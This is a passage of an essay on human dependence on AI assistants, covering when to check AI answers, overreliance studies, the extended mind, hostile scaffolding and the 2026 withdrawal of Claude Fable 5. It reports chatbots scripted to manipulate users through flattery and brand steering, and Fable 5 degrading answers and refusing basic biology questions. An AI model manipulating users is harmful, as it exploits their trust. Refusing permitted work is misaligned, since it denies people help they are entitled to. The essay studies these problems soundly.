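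If the AI is 90% accurate, it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. On average, she accepts 85.5 of those answers and overrides 4.5, and gets 3.15 of the overridden ones right herself. She also catches 5 of the AI's 10 errors and replaces 3.5 of them with correct answers. She ends up with about 92 correct answers, compared with 90 if she had accepted everything.

Suppose a person reviews 100 answers from an AI that is 99% accurate. She has only one error to find and 99 correct answers that she could wrongly change. She ends up with about 98 correct answers, whereas accepting everything would have given her 99.

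In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the share she gets right by checking is

0.95*a* + (0.05*a* × 0.7) + (0.5(1 − *a*) × 0.7) = 0.35 + 0.635*a*.

This equals *a* when the AI is about 95.9% accurate. Below that level, checking helps her, and above it she does better by always following the AI.

| Correct answers from the AI, out of 100 | Her score if she always follows it | Her score if she checks |
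|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 79 |
| 80 | 80 | 86 |
| 90 | 90 | 92 |
| 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 99 | 99 | 98 |

The threshold depends on how well she checks. If she wrongly overrode only 1% of the AI's correct answers, checking would help until the AI was about 99% accurate. Higher stakes alone do not change the result. If checking makes her more likely to be wrong, it does so on important questions too, unless she checks those more carefully.

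The calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's, so that she is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is. But the questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her. If she could answer only 30% of those correctly, checking the 90%-accurate AI would raise her score from 90 to just 90.15. The calculation also assumes that she can return to an answer she has doubted. If she always replaced it with a different one, and each question had a single correct answer, she would score 89, which is lower than if she had not checked.

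Researchers who study how people work with AI face the same problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) notes that when an AI is much more accurate than people, those who follow it blindly are likely to do about as well as those who evaluate its answers. Leaving people out would then give the best results.

Once an AI is good enough, accuracy alone cannot justify thinking for oneself. One could still defend doing so by pointing to the effect on other people, the possibility that the AI is misleading its users, or some value other than being right.

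### Shared errors

Suppose 1,000 people answer 100 questions, each with 99% accuracy. If their errors are independent, about ten people get any given question wrong, and the others can correct them. If all 1,000 follow the same AI, which is also 99% accurate, they make the same number of errors in total, but they all get the same question wrong, so none of them can correct the others.

Askell and Carlsmith raise this problem when they discuss how far Claude should act on its own judgment. Because Claude has so many conversations, its errors can be repeated across them and be harder to correct than one person's. Shared errors also weaken Hardwig's remedy of asking another expert, because asking the same model again, or a colleague who consulted it, does not give a fully independent second opinion.

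This is a good reason for some people to keep reaching their own conclusions, even if each of them would be right slightly more often by following the AI. But the reason applies mainly to societies and professions. A hospital can ask a few of its doctors to diagnose without AI so that it can compare their diagnoses with the AI's, but an individual patient would still be better off with the more accurate diagnosis.

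### Manipulation

An accuracy figure is an average over some set of questions. An assistant could be right about nearly everything and still mislead people on the few subjects where its maker, or someone paying its maker, wants a particular answer. A user who stopped checking because the average was high would have no protection on those subjects.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest a way for Claude to notice when it may be manipulating someone. It should be wary of influencing a person in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. Users cannot apply this test, because they do not see what Claude does not disclose.

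Users also seem poor at noticing manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted manipulative behaviour into both conversations, including flattery, favouring a brand and slipping in content the user had not asked for. Participants could flag any turn that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted turns. Those who had no help spotting manipulation followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards.

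These figures do not show how much the steering changed people's choices, because no group received the same recommendations without it. Some participants would probably have chosen the same hotel anyway. Human coders also did not always agree that a conversation contained the scripted behaviour, so people may have had nothing to flag in some turns.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an earlier shopping experiment with sponsored products, in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that the chatbot was steering them. In another experiment, people who did notice often chose the promoted product anyway. Thinking for oneself is therefore a weak defence against manipulation if it only means staying alert during the conversation. Comparing the answer with a source that has different interests will probably work better.

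### Having the right answer without understanding it

A woman who asks whether she can take two medicines together usually just wants the correct answer. A student who asks why they interact wants to understand, so that she can explain the interaction to someone else and predict what would happen with a third medicine. She can accept a true answer on authority and still be unable to do either. Hardwig, for example, believes relativity physics is correct but says he lacks the mathematics even to read the books that support it.

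However accurate AI becomes, people still have a reason to think through problems themselves, which is to understand them. But that is no reason to prefer their own answers. The student can work through the problem, get a different result from the AI and conclude that she has probably made a mistake. Even Grundmann's rule permits this, because it only stops her from treating her reasoning as evidence about the answer. An assistant can also help her find the mistake.

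Understanding the answers one trusts matters more in some subjects than in others. Few people need to understand how their phone corrects for errors in its signal. But a voter who repeats an AI's correct verdict on a tax reform and cannot give any reason for it seems to lack something, even more so when the question is a moral one.

### How workers say they check

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant gave three examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI, in themselves and in their ability to evaluate its output.

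Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%. The odds that they reported it were about half as high for each additional point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task.

Some people checked the answers thoroughly, such as a nurse who had used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and compared it with her hospital's guidelines. Others had no time to check, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. In 58 of the 319 responses, people described obstacles to checking the AI's answers, such as knowing too little about the subject. These people are in the position of Hardwig's patient, except that they often have no other expert to ask.

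The survey does not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People should check less when they have good reason to be confident, as the example of the 100 questions shows. The survey did not measure whether the AI's answers were right, so we don't know whether people were confident in the right cases. It also relied on people's own reports of their thinking, and a correlation does not show that confidence reduced it.

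### When explanations help

An AI that explains its answer gives the user something to check. In earlier experiments, however, explanations generally did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers concluded that people are too inclined to trust the AI or to avoid effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations had been about as much work as doing the task, and tested this in five studies with 731 people.

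Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted a path through the maze to explain its suggestion, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The outcome measured was how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In a maze, this rate comes close to measuring overreliance, because anyone can find the error by checking.

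- **Difficulty of the task.** Highlighted paths made no reliable difference in small and medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the way unaided took much more work.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the AI gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.
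- **Obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is partly a choice, and designers can influence it by making answers easier to check.

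This is encouraging, but the mazes made explanations easy to check. A wrong suggestion always came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, whereas an assistant can give a plausible argument for a false answer. For a programmer, a test that fails when the code is wrong resembles the blue path more than a paragraph about why the code should work does.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. It contrasts this with offloading, where a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the problem.

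The three main experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some questions and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

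People without the AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the AI gave them more wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure overstates the overreliance because many participants would have made the same mistakes without help. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. The experiment also shows why the independence assumption matters. The AI's errors were ones people already tend to make, so anyone who checked a wrong answer against their first intuition would have found that the two agreed.

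In the example of the 100 questions, the woman was assumed to override 50% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. Participants overrode 20.2% and 7.3%, respectively. At these rates, she would score about 89 with a 90%-accurate AI, slightly worse than if she always followed it. This is only an illustration, since people might check differently if they knew how accurate the AI was.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed more of its correct ones. If the woman overrode answers at the same rates as this group, she would score about 91. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, we cannot tell from the experiment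 which of them helped. Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. They did not warn participants that the assistant had been made to err, and participants' trust may have suited the assistants they normally used. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that structured puzzles demonstrate the effect clearly but do not fully represent how people use AI. Even so, participants' trust changed little when the assistant was often wrong, although they could have checked its answers with simple reasoning.

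### Missing signs of failure

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers an explanation for why people find it hard to adjust their trust. Most tools give some sign when they stop working. A damaged shovel looks damaged and feels wrong. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how scans go wrong and pause one if a patient fails to hold their breath. Pilots memorize what to do when a warning light comes on.

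Such signs let a person use a tool without thinking about it and become attentive when something seems wrong. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems usually lack these signs. Researchers know, for example, that AI is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, but a user usually cannot tell whether her question is one of them. The system's stated confidence is also unreliable, because small changes to an input can make the system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

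They connect this to autonomy through metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. Doubt normally makes a person slow down. If a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, she feels no doubt and keeps making decisions that do not serve her aims. With only a general claim about the system's accuracy to go on, she can rely on it too much or too little.

Some examples come from image recognition, such as systems that mistake other yellow objects for bananas. The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. Code often fails visibly when someone runs it, but a user who has not read a book gets no sign that a date in its summary is wrong.

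Someone who cannot check the answer in front of her can still learn how reliable an AI is by checking a sample of its other answers. The chance that 20 randomly chosen answers are all correct is about 12% if the AI is 90% accurate and about 82% if it is 99% accurate. Finding no errors in 20 answers is therefore moderate evidence that the AI's accuracy is closer to 99% than to 90%, and finding none in 50 is much stronger.

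The sample of questions she checks has to resemble the ones she will rely on the AI for, because she can learn little about its answers on drug doses from a good record on history. She also has to check a new sample when the company changes the model. And she can only use questions whose answers she can verify another way, which is hardest on the subjects where she needs the AI most.

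## Tools that become part of a person's thinking, and who controls them

Some philosophers would say that a driver who can no longer cross her own city without a navigation device still has the ability to find her way, because the device has become part of how she thinks. On their view, deskilling is often less of a loss than it looks. But if a device can be part of someone's thinking, it matters who controls the device.

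### Otto's notebook

Players of the video game Tetris rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, report that rotating a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape for them, we would call this thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to describe pressing the button differently just because the button is outside the skull.

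According to what philosophers call the parity principle, if a part of the world does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in a person's head, then it is part of that person's thinking.

Their best-known example is about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too:

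1. What makes something a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her.
3. Being outside the body is not, by itself, a relevant difference.
4. Therefore, the entry is one of Otto's beliefs, and his mind extends into the notebook.

One objection to the second step is that somebody might take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, or she might drink too much, and neither possibility means that she has no beliefs now. Another objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They answer that he uses the notebook so constantly that mentioning it in every explanation of his behaviour would be as pointless as mentioning Inga's beliefs about her own memory.

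"The Extended Mind" does not count everything a person looks up as a belief. Otto's case is clear because he rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also wrote each entry down because he had consciously accepted it. The paper leaves open whether this last condition is necessary.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. The driver and her device can cross the city as well as she once could alone. She can't do it without the device, but Clark and Chalmers reject the idea that only what people carry in their heads is really theirs. They think a tool has to be reliably there when needed. So whether the driver has lost an ability or moved it depends on how secure her access to the device is.

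### An assistant is not a notebook

Clark applied the theory to generative AI in a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. According to the podcast *Extending minds with generative AI*, he treats AI as a continuation of people's long history of thinking with tools. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which means taking care over which tools to think with and how far to trust them. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." He does not consider this good or bad in itself, but he told *New Scientist* that it leaves people vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack cuts off the services.

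An AI assistant meets some of the conditions better than others:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without it | Yes | For the heaviest users |
| The information is easily available | Yes, unless he loses it | Yes, while the company provides the service |
| The person trusts it automatically | Yes | Often |
| The person accepted the content earlier | Yes | For notes the user saved, but not for new answers |

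In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for counting as part of a person's mind, unless that person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now fits many people.

The last row of the table separates two things an assistant does. When it stores a user's notes and plans, it works much like Otto's notebook. When it writes a user's letter to an estranged brother, it produces sentences the user had never thought of, let alone accepted. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that extension does not fit such cases well, and proposes a concept between intention and extension, because the AI contributes while the person is still working out what to write. The paper also lists risks, including loss of authenticity, imbalances of power and the atrophy of creative ability.

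Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can be part of someone's mind, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. An AI assistant might qualify in the same way, but like the waiter, and unlike a notebook, it has habits of its own, and a company usually controls it.

Training affects what an assistant will help with and how well. At its release in June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A company can also change an assistant's behavior overnight. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users' anger when OpenAI suddenly changed the models in ChatGPT. Otto's notebook has no trained behavior for a company to change, and nobody earns money from how often he opens it.

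Automatic trust is the most troublesome of the conditions. It helps make a tool part of a person's mind, but trust that never varies cannot respond to how reliable the tool is. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else had written in his notebook, and leave the question open. People can be fooled this way. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment described in New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words as a memory aid. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, agrees with the philosopher Kim Sterelny that automatic acceptance should not be a condition.

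### Supports for thinking

In 2010, Sterelny proposed a broader theory, that people build surroundings that support their thinking, much as beavers build dams, and that only a few of these supports are plausible parts of anyone's mind. Colombetti and Krueger, in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, explain that he compares supports by how much a person trusts them, how closely they and the person have adapted to each other, and how many people share them. Otto's notebook is an extreme case because he trusts it completely, has adapted it to his own use and shares it with nobody. Sterelny considers the boundary between a part of the mind and a mere resource arbitrary, though he does not say that the extended mind theory is false.

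On this account, the driver has lost an ability and gained a support, while on Clark and Chalmers's account she has the ability in a new form. Both accounts are consistent with what she can do with the device and what she can't do without it. The difference between them may matter more when someone takes the device away. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If that is right, deleting years of notes that someone kept with an assistant may be closer to injuring that person than to cancelling a subscription.

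Sterelny's comparisons also help explain why an assistant can be hard to replace. A professional cook's knives become adapted to the cook, who also adapts to them. Likewise, a programmer who has learned how to phrase requests for one model, and where it tends to go wrong, would have to relearn some of this with another.

Sterelny thinks people have good reason to trust resources that many others share. It would be hard to mislead one passenger by changing the maps in an underground station, because other passengers use them and would notice. An AI assistant may have hundreds of millions of users, but each talks to it privately. If it recommends a bad hotel to one user, the others don't see the recommendation and can't correct it.

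### Supports that work against the user

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett dispute Sterelny's conclusion that manipulation through shared resources is unlikely to be a serious problem. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. They call it benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's.

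The main example is the slot machine. Early machines had mechanical reels, and a player who watched them long enough could estimate the odds. Modern machines choose the result with a random number generator, then stop the reels to match. Suppose each of three reels has ten visible stops, and the jackpot needs one particular stop on each. The chance of winning it appears to be one in 1,000. But if the generator chooses among 50 hidden stops for each reel, and only one corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is one in 125,000. The inventor's patent describes the importance of a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has.

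Players use the reels to judge whether to continue, and the reels mislead them in the casino's favour. Some casinos also track individual players. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would predict when losses were about to make a player stop, and send a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers just before that point. It backfired because players disliked the interruption, but casinos adopted less obtrusive methods.

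Timms and Spurrett point out in reply to Sterelny that a casino controls everything its customers see, and doesn't need to single anyone out because it profits from all of them. Phones and apps give other companies similar control. A person talking to an assistant is in a position comparable to that of the casino's customers, especially if the assistant remembers what persuaded them last time.

An assistant that gives a student a wrong date harms her, but it isn't hostile, because nobody gains. It is hostile if it keeps her talking late into the night because the company earns more from long conversations. Deskilling is harder to classify. A programmer who can no longer work alone is less likely to stop using the assistant, so his loss benefits the company even if nobody planned it. Timms and Spurrett judge hostility relative to a particular task, so the same assistant can be benign when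 he needs to finish a program today and hostile when he is trying to learn how to write one. The idea has since grown into a wider study of how tools and surroundings harm people's thinking, which *Scaffolding Bad* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, 2025) introduces.

### The ability to leave

Even when an assistant is reliable and its user endorses depending on it, the company that controls it may still be free to turn it against her. A third test of healthy dependence is therefore whether she could stop using the assistant, or switch to another, without more hardship than she could reasonably bear.

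Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps to explain why this matters even if the company never does anything wrong. Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose kind master never hits him or gives him an unwelcome order is still unfree, in Pettit's view, because he acts only with his master's permission and has to stay in his favour. Pettit calls the freedom that the slave lacks non-domination. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted.

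Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If a company will almost certainly never misuse its power over an assistant, it is unclear what freedom its customers lack. Pettit answers that their security then depends on the company's goodwill. That goodwill can change, for example when the company runs short of money or gets a new owner.

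A company's power to raise an assistant's price, alter its answers or close an account is not enough for it to dominate users. A baker can refuse to sell someone bread, but does not dominate a customer who can go to the bakery next door. Pettit has argued similarly that workers who can easily find another job are not at the mercy of any one employer. How well his account of domination fits an AI company depends on what the user would lose, how hard it would be to switch, and whether contracts, laws or courts limit what the company can do.

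Concern about who controls a tool hardly applies to a man who wants a small program for his club's membership list, because he could use a different assistant tomorrow. It applies more to a programmer whose whole way of working depends on one company's model, if his contract lets the company change the model at any time. It applies most to someone who has confided in an assistant for years and has no copy of the conversations, because no other assistant would have access to them.

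The ability to leave protects people mainly against changes they notice. Customers can leave when a price rises, but someone who does not realise that her assistant is steering her towards a particular brand has no reason to.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can quickly cut off people's access to an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

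According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and did not specify the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day and left its other models running. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

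Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, which sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 was worse than before and refused to answer basic biology questions.

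The software company Cosmic, whose customers run AI agents through its service, switched every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so those customers barely had to react. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports no downtime, although the company has an obvious reason to say so.

Others looked for alternatives. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese website IT168, quotes Yash Patel, head of the AI company Applied Compute. Patel reported hearing more in the past month than in the previous year about firms that did not want to be locked in to one supplier. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, saw an opportunity for a Chinese competitor. On July 12, after Fable had returned, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged that OpenAI was winning users simply because access to Fable was uncertain. These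 accounts come from businesses and commentators, so they offer little evidence of what ordinary users did.

The case is a weak test of dependence because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Hardly anyone could have lost a skill by relying on it in that time, and people could return to the model they had used the week before. The same order against a model that people had relied on for years would have done much more damage.

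The US Commerce Department's order is more instructive as an example of unchecked power. Pettit does not regard every law as domination, because citizens can share control of their government through elections, courts and public protest. A user in Brazil or Germany has no such control over the Commerce Department. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Users could ask Anthropic to follow the same kind of process, since it can also withdraw a model or change its terms.

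In July they had some success. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because of concerns about computing capacity. Instead, from July 20, it included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions, with limits. Subscribers on cheaper plans still had to pay by use after a one-time credit of $100. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

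### Making it easier to leave

Otto could copy his notebook. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a portable record of the user's conversations, saved notes and instructions, in a form that another assistant can read. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to receive, in a machine-readable format, personal data they have provided to a company. Portable records would help most with the parts of an assistant that resemble a notebook, but they cannot transfer the model's trained dispositions. A person who has confided in an assistant for years could take the history elsewhere and still find that the new assistant responds differently.

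Using several providers protects against the failure of any one of them, if they fail independently. Suppose two services are each unavailable on 1% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on the same day about once every 27 years. If half of each service's failures have a shared cause, both will be down about once every 200 days. Two American companies are subject to the same government, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release. Cosmic's arrangement offered even less protection, because it replaced one Anthropic model with another.

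Open-weight models give users more control. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A company cannot withdraw or alter a copy on someone else's computer, which makes that copy more like Otto's notebook than any online service is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones in quality, and finds that open models cost less.

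But few people can run such a model themselves, and those who pay a hosting company to do it depend on that company instead. Owning a copy also doesn't show a person how its maker trained it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A user can control a model that was trained to favour somebody else's interests.

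The easiest remedy is to notify users before changes. A month's warning would let a programmer save his records, compare the old model with the new one and decide whether to stay. Platformer also supports showing users which model is answering, which would have helped people whose requests went to Opus 4.8 when they had asked for Fable. Advance notice can't help when an order takes effect the same evening, and it is of limited use to someone who has no alternative.

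All four remedies make people less dependent on a particular company, but not less dependent on AI. A programmer with portable records, accounts at three companies and an open-weight model on his own computer doesn't need any one company. But if he can't write software without AI, he can only choose which model to depend on.

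## Handing a decision to an AI system

A man who has not spoken to his brother for a long time can use an assistant in several ways. He can ask it for information, such as whether a letter will arrive before his brother's birthday, and decide for himself what to do. He can ask its advice on whether to write at all, then consider its reasons and perhaps reject them. He can defer to it, adopting its judgment because the assistant gave it, without weighing the reasons. Or he can delegate, and have it make the decision or write and send the letter for him.

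Deference and delegation often go together, but a person can do one without the other. If an AI assistant tells someone that he owes his brother an apology and he simply believes it, he has deferred, even if he writes every word of the apology himself. If he already knows what he wants to say and asks the assistant to write it, he has delegated the writing but has not deferred about what to say.

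### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes five roles a user can have when an AI agent carries out a task. An agent here is software that is built around one or more AI models and can act, for instance by searching the web or clicking a button.

| Role | What the user does | How the user can intervene | In the case of the letter |
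|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and leads the work | Controls every step | He writes the letter and asks for help with a sentence |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over | He and the agent each draft parts, and he edits them all |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback | Can ask for changes but not make them | The agent asks what he wants to say and writes the letter |
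| Approver | Approves important actions and solves problems the agent cannot | Can accept or refuse | He reads the finished letter and agrees to send it |
| Observer | Watches | Can only switch the agent off | The agent writes to his brother, and he reads the copies |

The essay illustrates the difference between a consultant and an approver with an agent that prepares a research report. The agent may ask what the report should achieve if it treats the user as a consultant, but if it treats the user as an approver, it picks a format and asks for confirmation. The essay's main argument is that developers can choose how independently an agent works, however capable it is, so a very capable agent can still consult its user before every step.

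Approvers can lose interest and start agreeing to everything, which the essay calls rubber-stamping. The man who changed a few words of the assistant's letter and posted it was nearly an approver, although he could edit the text.

The five roles describe how much control a user has, but not whether he uses it to form his own judgment. An operator who asks "Is this right?" after every sentence and accepts every answer controls each step of the work but defers to the AI's judgment each time.

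### When delegating is worth it

Deciding whether to delegate is what *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) calls a second-order decision, the choice of a strategy that avoids an ordinary decision or makes it easier. Someone might adopt a rule never to borrow money, pick a cereal at random, or take a small, reversible step, such as trying night classes before committing to law school. Delegation is another such strategy and can range from consulting a friend to giving a trustee full authority.

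Their general principle is that rational people try to minimise the burden of making decisions plus the losses from errors. The burden includes time, money, anxiety, boredom and the regret a person expects to feel. An error is any outcome worse than the best one available.

Suppose a woman needs home insurance and values her time at $20 an hour. Comparing policies would take her five hours, and she would have a 20% chance of choosing one that costs her $500 more than the best one. Explaining her needs to an AI assistant would take 15 minutes, and the assistant would have a 10% chance of making the same mistake.

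| | Deciding herself | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | $100 | $5 |
| Expected cost of error | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $200 | $55 |

She should delegate, because it saves her $145. In general, if *c* is the cost of deciding, *p* the chance of an error and *L* the loss from it, she should delegate when

*c*₂ + *p*₂*L* < *c*₁ + *p*₁*L*,

where 1 stands for deciding herself and 2 for delegating.

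Delegating can be worthwhile even if the assistant makes more mistakes than she does. If it made the mistake 30% of the time, delegating would cost $155, which is still less than $200. At that error rate, the assistant would be worth using whenever a mistake costs less than $950. Above that, its extra errors would outweigh the time it saves.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that delegation often saves one person effort by shifting it to another. A friend who agrees to choose someone's insurance may spend an evening on it. Delegating to an AI assistant removes most of that burden. It also removes a common reason people make small decisions themselves, which is that they don't want to trouble others.

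The calculation so far counts only effort and results. Now let *V* be the value to her of having made the decision herself, apart from how it turns out. She should then delegate only if

*c*₂ + *p*₂*L* + *V* < *c*₁ + *p*₁*L*.

This changes the answer when *V* is more than $145. Few people care that much about having chosen their own insurance. But suppose the same figures applied to planning a trip for her mother's seventieth birthday, with a 20% chance of a plan she would pay $500 to undo. She and her mother might both value the thought that went into the trip, so *V* could easily be more than $145.

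A better assistant would raise this threshold, but never above $200, because the most any assistant could save her is the full cost of deciding herself. If *V* is above $200, she should plan the trip herself no matter how good AI becomes. If it is between $145 and $200, she should plan it herself today but delegate once an assistant is good enough.

The threshold is much higher when mistakes are expensive. With a possible loss of $50,000, as in some medical decisions, deciding herself would cost $10,100 and delegating would cost $5,005. *V* would have to exceed $5,095 to justify deciding herself. So someone can reasonably insist on planning a birthday herself and still accept a diagnosis from whoever is most accurate.

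*V* can also be negative. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that people sometimes want to avoid responsibility even for decisions they would get right. They cite Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century political thinker, who defended independent judges partly because a king could then avoid blame for necessary but unpopular rulings. A manager who has an AI system choose which employees to dismiss gets the same relief. But the employees lose a person who can answer for the decision, and the manager does not count that loss when deciding whether to delegate.

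### Why values differ from facts

The woman choosing insurance can compare prices later to find out whether she made a mistake. Nobody can check the letter this way, because whether an apology would be a mistake depends on whether the man wronged his brother and what he wants from him now.

Many philosophers think there would be something odd about simply believing what an AI assistant said about moral questions, even if it were extremely reliable on them. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives the example of a person who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. It seems fine for this person to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but strange to let the friend settle whether eating them is wrong. Hills uses the term "trusting pure moral testimony" for believing a moral claim only because someone else made it.

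Her explanation is that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict. They can also do this in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, as they do in learning to swim. Her argument then runs as follows:

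1. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, the person has to grasp them.
3. Pure moral testimony gives a person the verdict without the reasons.
4. Therefore, a person who acts only on such testimony may do the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth.

Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to. This third shopkeeper may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes it right.

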